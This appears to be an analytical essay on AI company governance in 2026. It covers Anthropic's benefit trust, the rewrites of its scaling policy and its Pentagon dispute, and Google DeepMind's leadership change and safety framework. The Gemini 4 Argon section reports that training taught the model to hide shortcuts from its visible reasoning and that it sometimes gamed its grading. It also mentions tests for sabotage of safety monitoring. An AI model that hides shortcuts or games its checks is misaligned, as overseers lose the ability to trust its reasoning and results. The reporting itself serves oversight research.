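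Secrecy is a more serious problem. The trust agreement, which sets out how trustees vote and perhaps how stockholders can dissolve the trust, was not public in early October 2026. Neither was a separate voting agreement that, according to loops, might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. loops thought Anthropic might publish both during the listing. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had argued much earlier that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. The prospectus partly resolves this concern, since it shows that outside stockholders now have very little power. The concern applies more strongly to the founders, who are also stockholders.

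Frazier also said he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for executives to refer release decisions to the board. Without one, the trust's directors could learn of a launch when the public does and find out only later that testers had objected. Their four votes would come too late, because customers would already be using the model and some of the damage might be irreversible. Requiring board approval for every small update would be impractical, but Anthropic could require it for any model that reaches a defined level of dangerous ability.

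The prospectus also does not commit the company to much. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites legal and policy experts who say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic will not slow the development of the most advanced models on its own and wants the whole industry to act together. He thinks the company understates both the danger and how much it would give up to reduce it. Some of this is how lawyers write prospectuses, since a company that promised investors it would pause, and then didn't, could face lawsuits. The cautious wording is therefore only weak evidence of what the leaders would do, but it leaves the trust's directors without a published standard they could hold management to. Anthropic's separate safety policy contains more specific commitments, but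 the company has changed those several times.

#### Pressure from investors without votes

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the founders' share was designed to resist investors, and it does this very well in votes. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC News that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's very high offer just because they distrusted him. Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer because the company is a public benefit corporation. A bidder also could not replace them by buying up the public's shares.

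But investors can put pressure on a company without voting. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power and has $131 billion in hand. Unless its revenue grows very quickly, the company will have to raise more money, and a low share price would make that more expensive. A low price would also reduce the value of employees' stock, making it easier for competitors to hire them away.

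The founders also have a personal interest in the share price. Reuters reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion before the listing, which would make each founder's stake worth about $21 billion. Their pledge to give away 80% reduces what they would keep, but they still have reason to care about the price because a higher one would give more to the causes they support.

No public benefit corporation this large has gone public before. Those already listed include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, which are much smaller and sell nothing that might be catastrophically dangerous. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She expects competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, to tempt American companies to loosen their own restrictions.

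Few companies have had a body like the trust, and their experience is discouraging. Fortune (2026) covered a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on "mission guardians", which can override investors in a for-profit company. Fortune counted only three companies that had ever had one. One was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where Fortune said the arrangement failed spectacularly. Ben & Jerry's accused its parent, Unilever, of dismissing the ice cream maker's chief executive for supporting its political activism. Another was OpenAI, whose board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman in 2023 but could not keep him from returning.

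Anthropic has fixed the weakness that Ben & Jerry's complained of, because the trust's directors, not a parent company, can hire and dismiss the chief executive. It may not have fixed OpenAI's weakness, because if the trust's four directors removed Dario Amodei, the other founders and much of the staff might leave with him, and nothing in the share structure would stop them.

### The trust and the four questions

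The charter that loops read requires Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or selling a majority of the shares. For information about ordinary releases, the trustees depend on the directors they elect. Two of these directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, which is a promising way for bad news to reach the trustees. Neither is an AI specialist, so much would depend on who briefs them.

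The trust has strong authority over who sits on the board but none over decisions about a particular model, so it is better suited to slow problems than to fast ones. If the trustees thought that management had been cutting back on testing for a year, they could elect directors who would stop it. If they learned on a Monday that a dangerous launch was planned for that Friday, they would have four days to persuade four directors to meet, agree and overrule the chief executive.

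The trust is more durable than any governance arrangement at OpenAI, except perhaps the Foundation's control of the company's board. Managers cannot dissolve it, the founders cannot rewrite it by themselves, and it will outlast them unless somebody changes it. Its weak point is that the founders and employees could rewrite it together, and they are the people most likely to agree with one another in a dispute with outsiders.

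The trust has used its power to appoint directors, but it is not publicly known to have opposed Anthropic's management. The trust and management may have settled any disagreements in private. The trust's most revealing public action may be leaving one of its four seats empty for more than four months while the company prepared to list and the chief executive could break a tie.

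## Anthropic's leaders rewrite one safety pledge and hold to another

In February 2026 Anthropic's leaders withdrew a promise to pause development if their safeguards fell behind their models. The same month they refused a demand from the US Defense Department and accepted a severe penalty for it. They then kept a model with dangerous hacking abilities from the general public for about two months, and in November they postponed training a later one. Dario Amodei was chief executive throughout, so a change of leader cannot explain why they dropped one commitment and kept another. The likelier explanation is that Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading AI companies by keeping the first commitment, but not by keeping the second.

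### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It matched dangerous abilities with the safeguards they required, an approach Anthropic (2026) later called if-then commitments. Each set of safeguards was an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The most demanding sentence, quoted in PC Gamer, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

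Anthropic had in effect promised to pause until it met safety standards that it had not written. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what safeguards those levels should require.

Anthropic also loosened parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late, according to its log of changes. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal a model. Anthropic argued that so few employees could do this that the risk hardly changed. Both revisions had reasonable explanations and made the policy easier to comply with.

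### What replaced it

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it could not commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally.

| Version | Date | Commitment on pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind the models' abilities |
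| 2.0 | October 2024 | Do not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Delay a "highly capable" model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same, with a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases |

Both conditions for a delay are hard to meet. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of one another, and one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic is not clearly ahead and cannot show that all its competitors are careful, so it need not delay. This is fairly close to the industry's situation. Even if Anthropic had a clear lead, its duty to delay would end once it no longer believed the lead was significant.

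The last row comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which was still current in early December. A promise to "strongly consider" a pause does not require a company to pause.

The change soon had practical consequences. Under the policy, a model counts as highly capable if it reaches a threshold for automating AI research, defined partly as doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic did not think its newest released model had reached that level, though it was uncertain. Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically sped up AI progress would have needed stronger safeguards before Anthropic could continue. Under the new one, Anthropic must do more safety work and reporting but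 must stop only if one of the two conditions applies.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and some of its disclosures are unflattering. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe hidden goals that affected all their behavior. But it rated catastrophic harm from such goals, if they existed, as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

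Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades itself on them, though it does not treat them as binding. The goals vary in difficulty. One required only that the company launch experimental security projects, which it did within six weeks. Another required an internal method that found ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met that goal in October, almost three months early.

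Under the policy's own rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. How the directors voted on version 3.0 is not publicly known.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its test results had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. One longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that more capable models exist before they end. Second, Anthropic had hoped that governments would act by the time models became this capable, and the US government had not. Third, a single company might be unable to meet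 the highest standards. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

These reasons rested on the argument that if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

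The argument is serious, but it applied nearly as well in 2023, when Anthropic already had strong competitors and no government had promised to regulate them. Anthropic made the promise anyway and presented it as a way to get other companies to follow. This partly worked, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But now that Anthropic has withdrawn the promise, other companies cannot learn much from its example.

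Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many close observers concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Their criticism holds even if Anthropic acted in good faith. A promise to pause is useful mainly when the company no longer wants to pause, and if the company can rewrite it at that point, employees and legislators who relied on it have gained very little. The timing also supports the critics. Anthropic acknowledged that no careful company had yet had to pause while others raced ahead, which means it withdrew the promise before it had to keep it. Two weeks before the withdrawal, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of the policy's thresholds for AI research.

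Anthropic deserves some credit for how it made the change. It could have filled in the blank safety levels with requirements that were easy to meet, which fewer people would have noticed. It considered this but decided that doing so would undermine the policy's purpose.

### The Defense Department's demand

Anthropic was willing to do military work. It says it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, in June 2024. Its contracts with the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved in the decision.

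In early 2026 the department demanded full access to Claude without these limits. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon*, the department threatened to end Anthropic's government work and label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for foreign adversaries and never before given to an American company. It also threatened to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry. The last two threats are hard to reconcile, because the label treats Claude as a danger to the military and using the Act treats it as essential.

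Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a Friday deadline to comply. Amodei answered that the company "cannot in good conscience accede", TechRadar reported. He thought that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Better technology could in principle remove the second objection but not the first. He told CBS News that Anthropic already supported about 98 to 99% of the military's potential uses, according to PPC Land.

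The government then carried out part of its threat. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and ordered every military contractor, supplier and partner to end all "commercial activity with Anthropic", as The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026) reported. Taken literally, the order would have barred Amazon and Google, which both work for the military, from supplying Anthropic with computing power. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a broad ban, and that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two limits.

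Amodei later apologized for an angry internal post that had leaked, but he did not change his terms. Anthropic repeated that operational decisions belong to the military and that its only concerns were the two exceptions.

Anthropic brought two cases against the government and has won one. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She permanently blocked the measures Anthropic had challenged before her. The Pentagon could stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, but it could not tell contractors to cut unrelated ties with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

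The other case, which Fortune's *Judge* (2026) describes as narrower, went to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court upheld the supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting, and Anthropic was considering what to do next (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 25 September 2026). Seven months after the refusal, Anthropic had kept both limits and still faced part of the penalty for them.

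### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026, while the dispute was in the courts, Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organizations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

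A restriction like this can reduce harm even if no competitor copies it. While only defenders have the model, they can repair flaws that attackers would otherwise use. This benefit shrinks as other companies catch up, so the restriction makes most sense for a company that is ahead. Such a company also loses fewer sales, because customers cannot get a similar model elsewhere. Anthropic still gave up about two months of general sales, although publicly calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising for it.

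On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In practice this resembles the original Responsible Scaling Policy, since Anthropic held back a dangerous ability until it considered its safeguards good enough. But Anthropic's leaders chose the standard and judged whether they had met it, about five months before the company's stock market listing.

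### A resignation, then a delay

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced that he was resigning in protest at how Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were developing AI. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", Harici reported. He thought they cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, according to an Associated Press report in The Business Journal (2026).

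Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of data. He knew firsthand how fast the two companies were trying to move, but not necessarily how well they tested finished models. He accused both of the same thing, so his resignation is poor evidence that Anthropic's leaders are more or less careful than OpenAI's. It does count against the idea that Anthropic's reputation for caution satisfies its own staff. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had left Anthropic seven months earlier, saying that his team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026)).

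More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had raised similar concerns in July, when they signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow down so that safety work could catch up, citing a sharp acceleration in AI progress since the summer. Pressure from employees may also have influenced him, but there is no public evidence that Coxon's resignation did.

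On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had acted on this by postponing the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that more than 100 technical employees had moved to safety projects from work that included pretraining, Coxon's old field. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

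Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But a model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

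Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei was describing how much the delay hurts Anthropic and Lifland was estimating how much time it gives everyone else. If so, Anthropic is giving up a lot for the time gained. But Lifland's estimate leaves out the main purpose of the delay, which was to make this model safer and harder to steal.

Lifland was more positive about another step Amodei announced. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this throughout a period of very rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. For now, Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment.

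### Why the military limits held

Anthropic would have borne the losses from both the pause and the military limits, but the pause could have led to much larger ones. It had no obvious end, because Anthropic might have had to wait for security that RAND thought no company could achieve alone, while customers and researchers went elsewhere. The limits affected 1 or 2% of the military's uses. The government's response increased the losses far beyond that, but Anthropic could still sell to nearly everyone else and could ask a court to undo the rest. Once the dispute was public, giving in would also have harmed Anthropic, since many employees had joined because of its principles.

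The limits were also more precise than the promise to pause. A company can usually tell whether a customer is asking for mass surveillance, even if people disagree about exactly where it begins. The promise to pause depended on whether a model had crossed a threshold that Anthropic's own scientists could not measure reliably. A vague promise is easier to withdraw because nobody can show exactly when the company should have kept it. The contracts also made the limits harder to change. Anthropic could rewrite its policy alone, but to change the limits, somebody else had to ask and Amodei had to agree in public.

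Competition explains less than Anthropic's account implies. The company dropped its pledge to pause because a pause by one developer might not lower the total risk. The same reasoning applies to surveillance, since the Pentagon can buy another company's model and use it to watch the same people, yet Amodei did not conclude that his refusal was pointless. A defender could reply that refusing one customer does not let a less careful company take the lead in AI, whereas a long pause might. That difference is real, but it means Anthropic keeps its commitments only if it can do so without losing its place at the frontier.

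Leaders who care about safety could sensibly drop a promise they think would backfire, explain why, and keep spending money and time on precautions that work. The restriction of Mythos and the delay in November both support this reading of Anthropic's leaders, since the rewritten policy probably required neither. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

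The less generous reading is that Anthropic puts competition first and is cautious only when competition allows it. It gave up the one commitment that could have made it lose its position. It restricted Mythos when it had a lead. It delayed pretraining two months after OpenAI had dropped a release of its own, and its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes a view between this reading and the more generous one, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes does not.

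The less generous reading explains the rewritten policy well but explains Anthropic's conduct toward the Pentagon poorly, because a company that cared only about its position would have found wording that Hegseth could accept. The evidence fits leaders who will give up a good deal of money for safety and principle but not their place among the leading companies. A long delay while a competitor was ahead would be strong evidence that they will give up more, but Anthropic has not yet made one.

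### The policy and the four questions

The Responsible Scaling Policy makes it hard for management to hide a bad result from everyone. The board and the trust receive each risk report, and at least 200 employees can read it without redactions. Employees can also report violations anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a member of the board.

Its authority is weaker. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable and tell the board and the trust afterwards. But if they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This puts an outside check on the argument leaders under competitive pressure are most likely to use. However, the leaders write the report, and they could avoid this check by resting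 their case mainly on other grounds.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is not durable, since five of its nine versions date from 2026. The policy did lead Anthropic to build better filters against biological weapons and to apply ASL-3 safeguards before it was sure that its models required them, but Anthropic never invoked its promise to pause.

Anthropic could make the next promise harder to withdraw by requiring the trust's consent, instead of its advice, for any change that weakens a commitment to delay or stop. In April 2026 the company gave the trust power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports, so this would extend an existing arrangement. A chief executive who wanted to drop such a commitment would then have to persuade trustees who own no shares in the company.

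## Google DeepMind changes leaders inside a public company

OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust each give people outside management some power over who runs the company. Google DeepMind, a unit of the listed company Alphabet, has no such body. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decides who leads the lab. DeepMind's founders tried for years to win separate legal status but failed in 2021. On 5 August 2026 one of them, Demis Hassabis, handed daily control of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer. Google's safety documents have become much fuller since early 2025, but that improvement began under Hassabis, who was also in charge when Google released a leading model without its safety documents and dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons.

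### Seven years of asking for independence

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google for around $650 million in 2014, according to *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026), a Reuters story published by ARY News. The founders also wanted a ban on military uses of their technology and an ethics board to oversee how Google used it. In 2019 the magazine 1843 reported that a contract from before the sale gave this board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created.

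In practice, the board hardly existed. Google never published the members' names. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, what seems to be the same board met only once, at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk came away unimpressed and co-founded OpenAI in December 2015.

The founders also looked for a legal structure that would put the lab beyond Google's control. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered one that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the lab's work instead.

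The founders had little to bargain with by then. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, according to its accounts, and depended on Google for money. Google could also fairly object that it would be paying for research it could not direct. Anthropic's founders set up their trust while they still controlled the company, whereas DeepMind's founders needed the consent of Google, which already owned DeepMind.

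In 2023, after ChatGPT surprised Google, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI lab, and made Hassabis chief executive of the combined unit. Hassabis now led many more researchers and was responsible for Gemini, Google's family of models. But he was also running a product that Alphabet's investors cared about, which made independence even less likely.

### The handover of August 2026

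*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*, Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, while Hassabis still advises on models and research. Hassabis's new post appears to carry little formal power, since he has few direct reports and Kavukcuoglu does not report to him.

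Google was under pressure at the time. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind a planned June launch. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, had gone to Anthropic. The announcement also said that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with three other prominent researchers to start a company. Alphabet's shares fell by 4 or 5%. Neither Nolan nor Reuters linked the model's delay to safety testing, so it is not evidence that Google was being careful.

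*Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) compares two competing explanations for the handover. Google and Hassabis say he chose to go. He had been passing Gemini and Google's consumer AI to Kavukcuoglu for about a year, he prefers science to management, and he believes AGI is close enough to need his full attention. He also wants more time for Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he runs.

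The less flattering explanation begins in 2024, when an embarrassing failure of Google's image generator led Hassabis to demand, and get, more control. That would make him responsible for Gemini when it fell behind. But this explanation is weaker if Kavukcuoglu had been taking over Gemini for a year, because much of the delay then happened under him, and Alphabet promoted him anyway.

Alphabet may simply have wanted a different emphasis. People who had worked with Hassabis told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money, though his allies rejected this. According to one unnamed source cited by ARY News, leaders of Google Cloud, which sells AI to businesses, welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment and expected Gemini to become more product-oriented. That wouldn't necessarily make Gemini less safe, because businesses want models that behave predictably. A more likely problem is that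 Google will give launch dates more weight when testers ask for extra time.

Neither explanation involves a dispute over safety, but the change could still affect safety because Hassabis had long expressed public concern about the risks. In 2023 he signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kavukcuoglu has spent 13 years at DeepMind and is much better known for building models than for his views on their dangers.

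#### Why Jeff Dean left a public company

Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Nolan reported that Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest. Dean did not accuse Google of releasing anything unsafe, so his comment is poor evidence about Google's safety work, though it is better evidence of how working at a listed company felt to him after 27 years at Google.

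Public investors could not have forced these decisions on Alphabet by voting, because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held a little over half the votes in 2025. Their pressure is indirect, for example through the share price.

Discovery Loop avoids some of this pressure, but Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply its computing power. Discovery Loop's legal form doesn't require caution either, which matters because Google's safety framework treats AI that can automate AI research as a potentially severe danger.

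### Late documents and a dropped pledge

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, it had promised to publish this sort of information. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published a model card.

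Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) meager when it appeared. Google said it would publish a fuller safety report only once for each family of models. In the card's May update, it put off the next such report until after the 2.5 series became generally available. The public could already use the preview, so people faced any risks before they could read about them. The schedule would make sense for a preview that reached only a few testers.

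In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust", according to Fortune (2025). They complained that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. This suggests that Google failed more at disclosure than at testing, though outsiders could not have known that in March.

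In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, Google published AI principles with a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons. It deleted the list in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the new principles as reflecting the company's "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

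Hassabis wanted a ban on military uses when he sold DeepMind, and 11 years later he put his name to the removal of a similar pledge at Google. Outsiders can't tell whether he had changed his mind or thought he could not win the argument inside the company. A person can sincerely believe that democracies need AI for defense, and deleting a pledge is not the same as building a weapon. Google's pledge was also easier to drop than Anthropic's military limits, because it was in a policy the company could edit alone.

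### The safety report on Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 4 Argon is the first flagship model Google has announced since the handover. Google introduced it on 30 September as a model for coding, office work and cyber defense (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google offered it first to cybersecurity defenders (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). The safety documents followed about two weeks later, with Argon's model card dated 13 October (Google DeepMind, *Model cards*).

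Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. It has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation, the kind of detail the British lawmakers had found missing. It also covers loss of control and whether the model might deliberately underperform on tests.

Google disclosed at least one embarrassing mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During a training run, it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The training had taught the model to hide its shortcuts from anyone reading its reasoning. Google could have kept quiet about the mistake, and other developers can learn from it, so publishing it is modest evidence of revealed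 commitment. Dragan and Popa also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

Compared only with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Argon makes the new leadership look more open. The comparison changes once Gemini 3 Pro is included:

| Model | Who ran the lab | What Google published |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Hassabis | No model card at release, then a short one |
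| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Hassabis | A separate report on dangerous capabilities, to accompany the launch |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Kavukcuoglu | A report of over 90 pages, about two weeks after the announcement |

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out nine months before Hassabis stepped aside. Google had also given outside evaluators such as Apollo Research early access to that model. These steps may have been a response to the criticism of Gemini 2.5 Pro or to new laws, such as California's, which began to require safety disclosures from large developers in 2026. Argon's report is longer, but it continues a practice that Kavukcuoglu inherited.

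### Who approves a dangerous model

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from April, so Kavukcuoglu inherited it. It is built around Critical Capability Levels, the abilities at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody added safeguards. A model that might help with cyberattacks goes through several steps:

1. Staff run early warning tests. They set an alert threshold somewhat below the critical level, so that they have time to react.
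2. If the model crosses the threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan.
3. If the model reaches the critical level, staff add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether it agrees. The model cannot go on general release until it does.

Version 3.1 does not identify this governance function. Version 2.0, from February 2025, named three councils that might approve a response plan: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. In 2025 Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council with Helen King, who worked on responsibility. All three were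 well informed, but they worked for the company whose models they were judging. The councils may still do the same job, but readers can't tell from the current framework.

According to Google, model releases need approval from Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum. Google's description of the forum doesn't identify its members. The AGI Futures Council is the only body with a stated link to Alphabet's board. It includes Alphabet directors and senior managers, and gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on AGI. It could be a good way for directors to learn about long-term risks, but it only advises and has no stated role in approving particular models.

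Alphabet's directors can still intervene, but the framework doesn't require them to. A dangerous model could go through every step without any director having to read the safety case.

#### How much room the rules leave

The framework also gives decision-makers considerable discretion. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they may consider whether other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. If so, a release by Google probably adds little danger. This reasoning works for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Google's framework requires no extra approval for decisions that rely on this argument, whereas Anthropic's board and trust must both approve a risk report that relies largely on it.

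This clause was already in version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), so Hassabis's team wrote it too. In most other ways version 3.1 is stricter. Version 3.0 gave its conditions for accepting a risk only as examples, and it set none for misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend), which it treated as exploratory. Version 3.1 removed the words "for example" and added a process for models that might be able to evade basic oversight.

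A disagreement over how much AI is speeding up Google's own research shows why it matters who applies these rules. The framework recommends stronger security against theft once a model has been used to speed up AI development, with "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". In October Google reported that AI had not significantly sped up its research process as a whole. On 29 November, The News International reported that Kavukcuoglu had called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

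The two statements may be compatible. AI can contribute a lot to progress without pushing it above its historical rate, and six weeks is a fairly long time in this field. Executives also like to sound optimistic in interviews. But if Kavukcuoglu is right, Google may be closer to a critical level than its report suggests. People inside the company decide when Google has reached that level, and the executive in charge of the lab would have to bear the cost of the extra security.

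### What four months can show

Very little evidence so far distinguishes Kavukcuoglu's priorities from Hassabis's. Only four months have passed since the handover, and there has been one flagship launch in that time. Hassabis mentioned Gemini 4 in his August memo to staff, so much of the work on it must have come before the change.

The August handover date is also a misleading way to divide responsibility between Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu. If Hassabis had been handing over Gemini for a year by then, Kavukcuoglu may deserve some credit for the Gemini 3 Pro report of November 2025 and some blame for the delays that followed. Hassabis still advises the lab, so his influence continued after August. Pichai was chief executive throughout, which may be the main reason for the continuity.

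A harder test would come if one of Google's models reached a critical level while OpenAI or Anthropic was ahead. If Kavukcuoglu held it back for several months to improve its safeguards, that would be strong evidence of commitment. Outsiders could also watch whether Google keeps publishing unflattering results once it is no longer trying to catch up, and whether senior safety staff stay.

### The lab and the four questions

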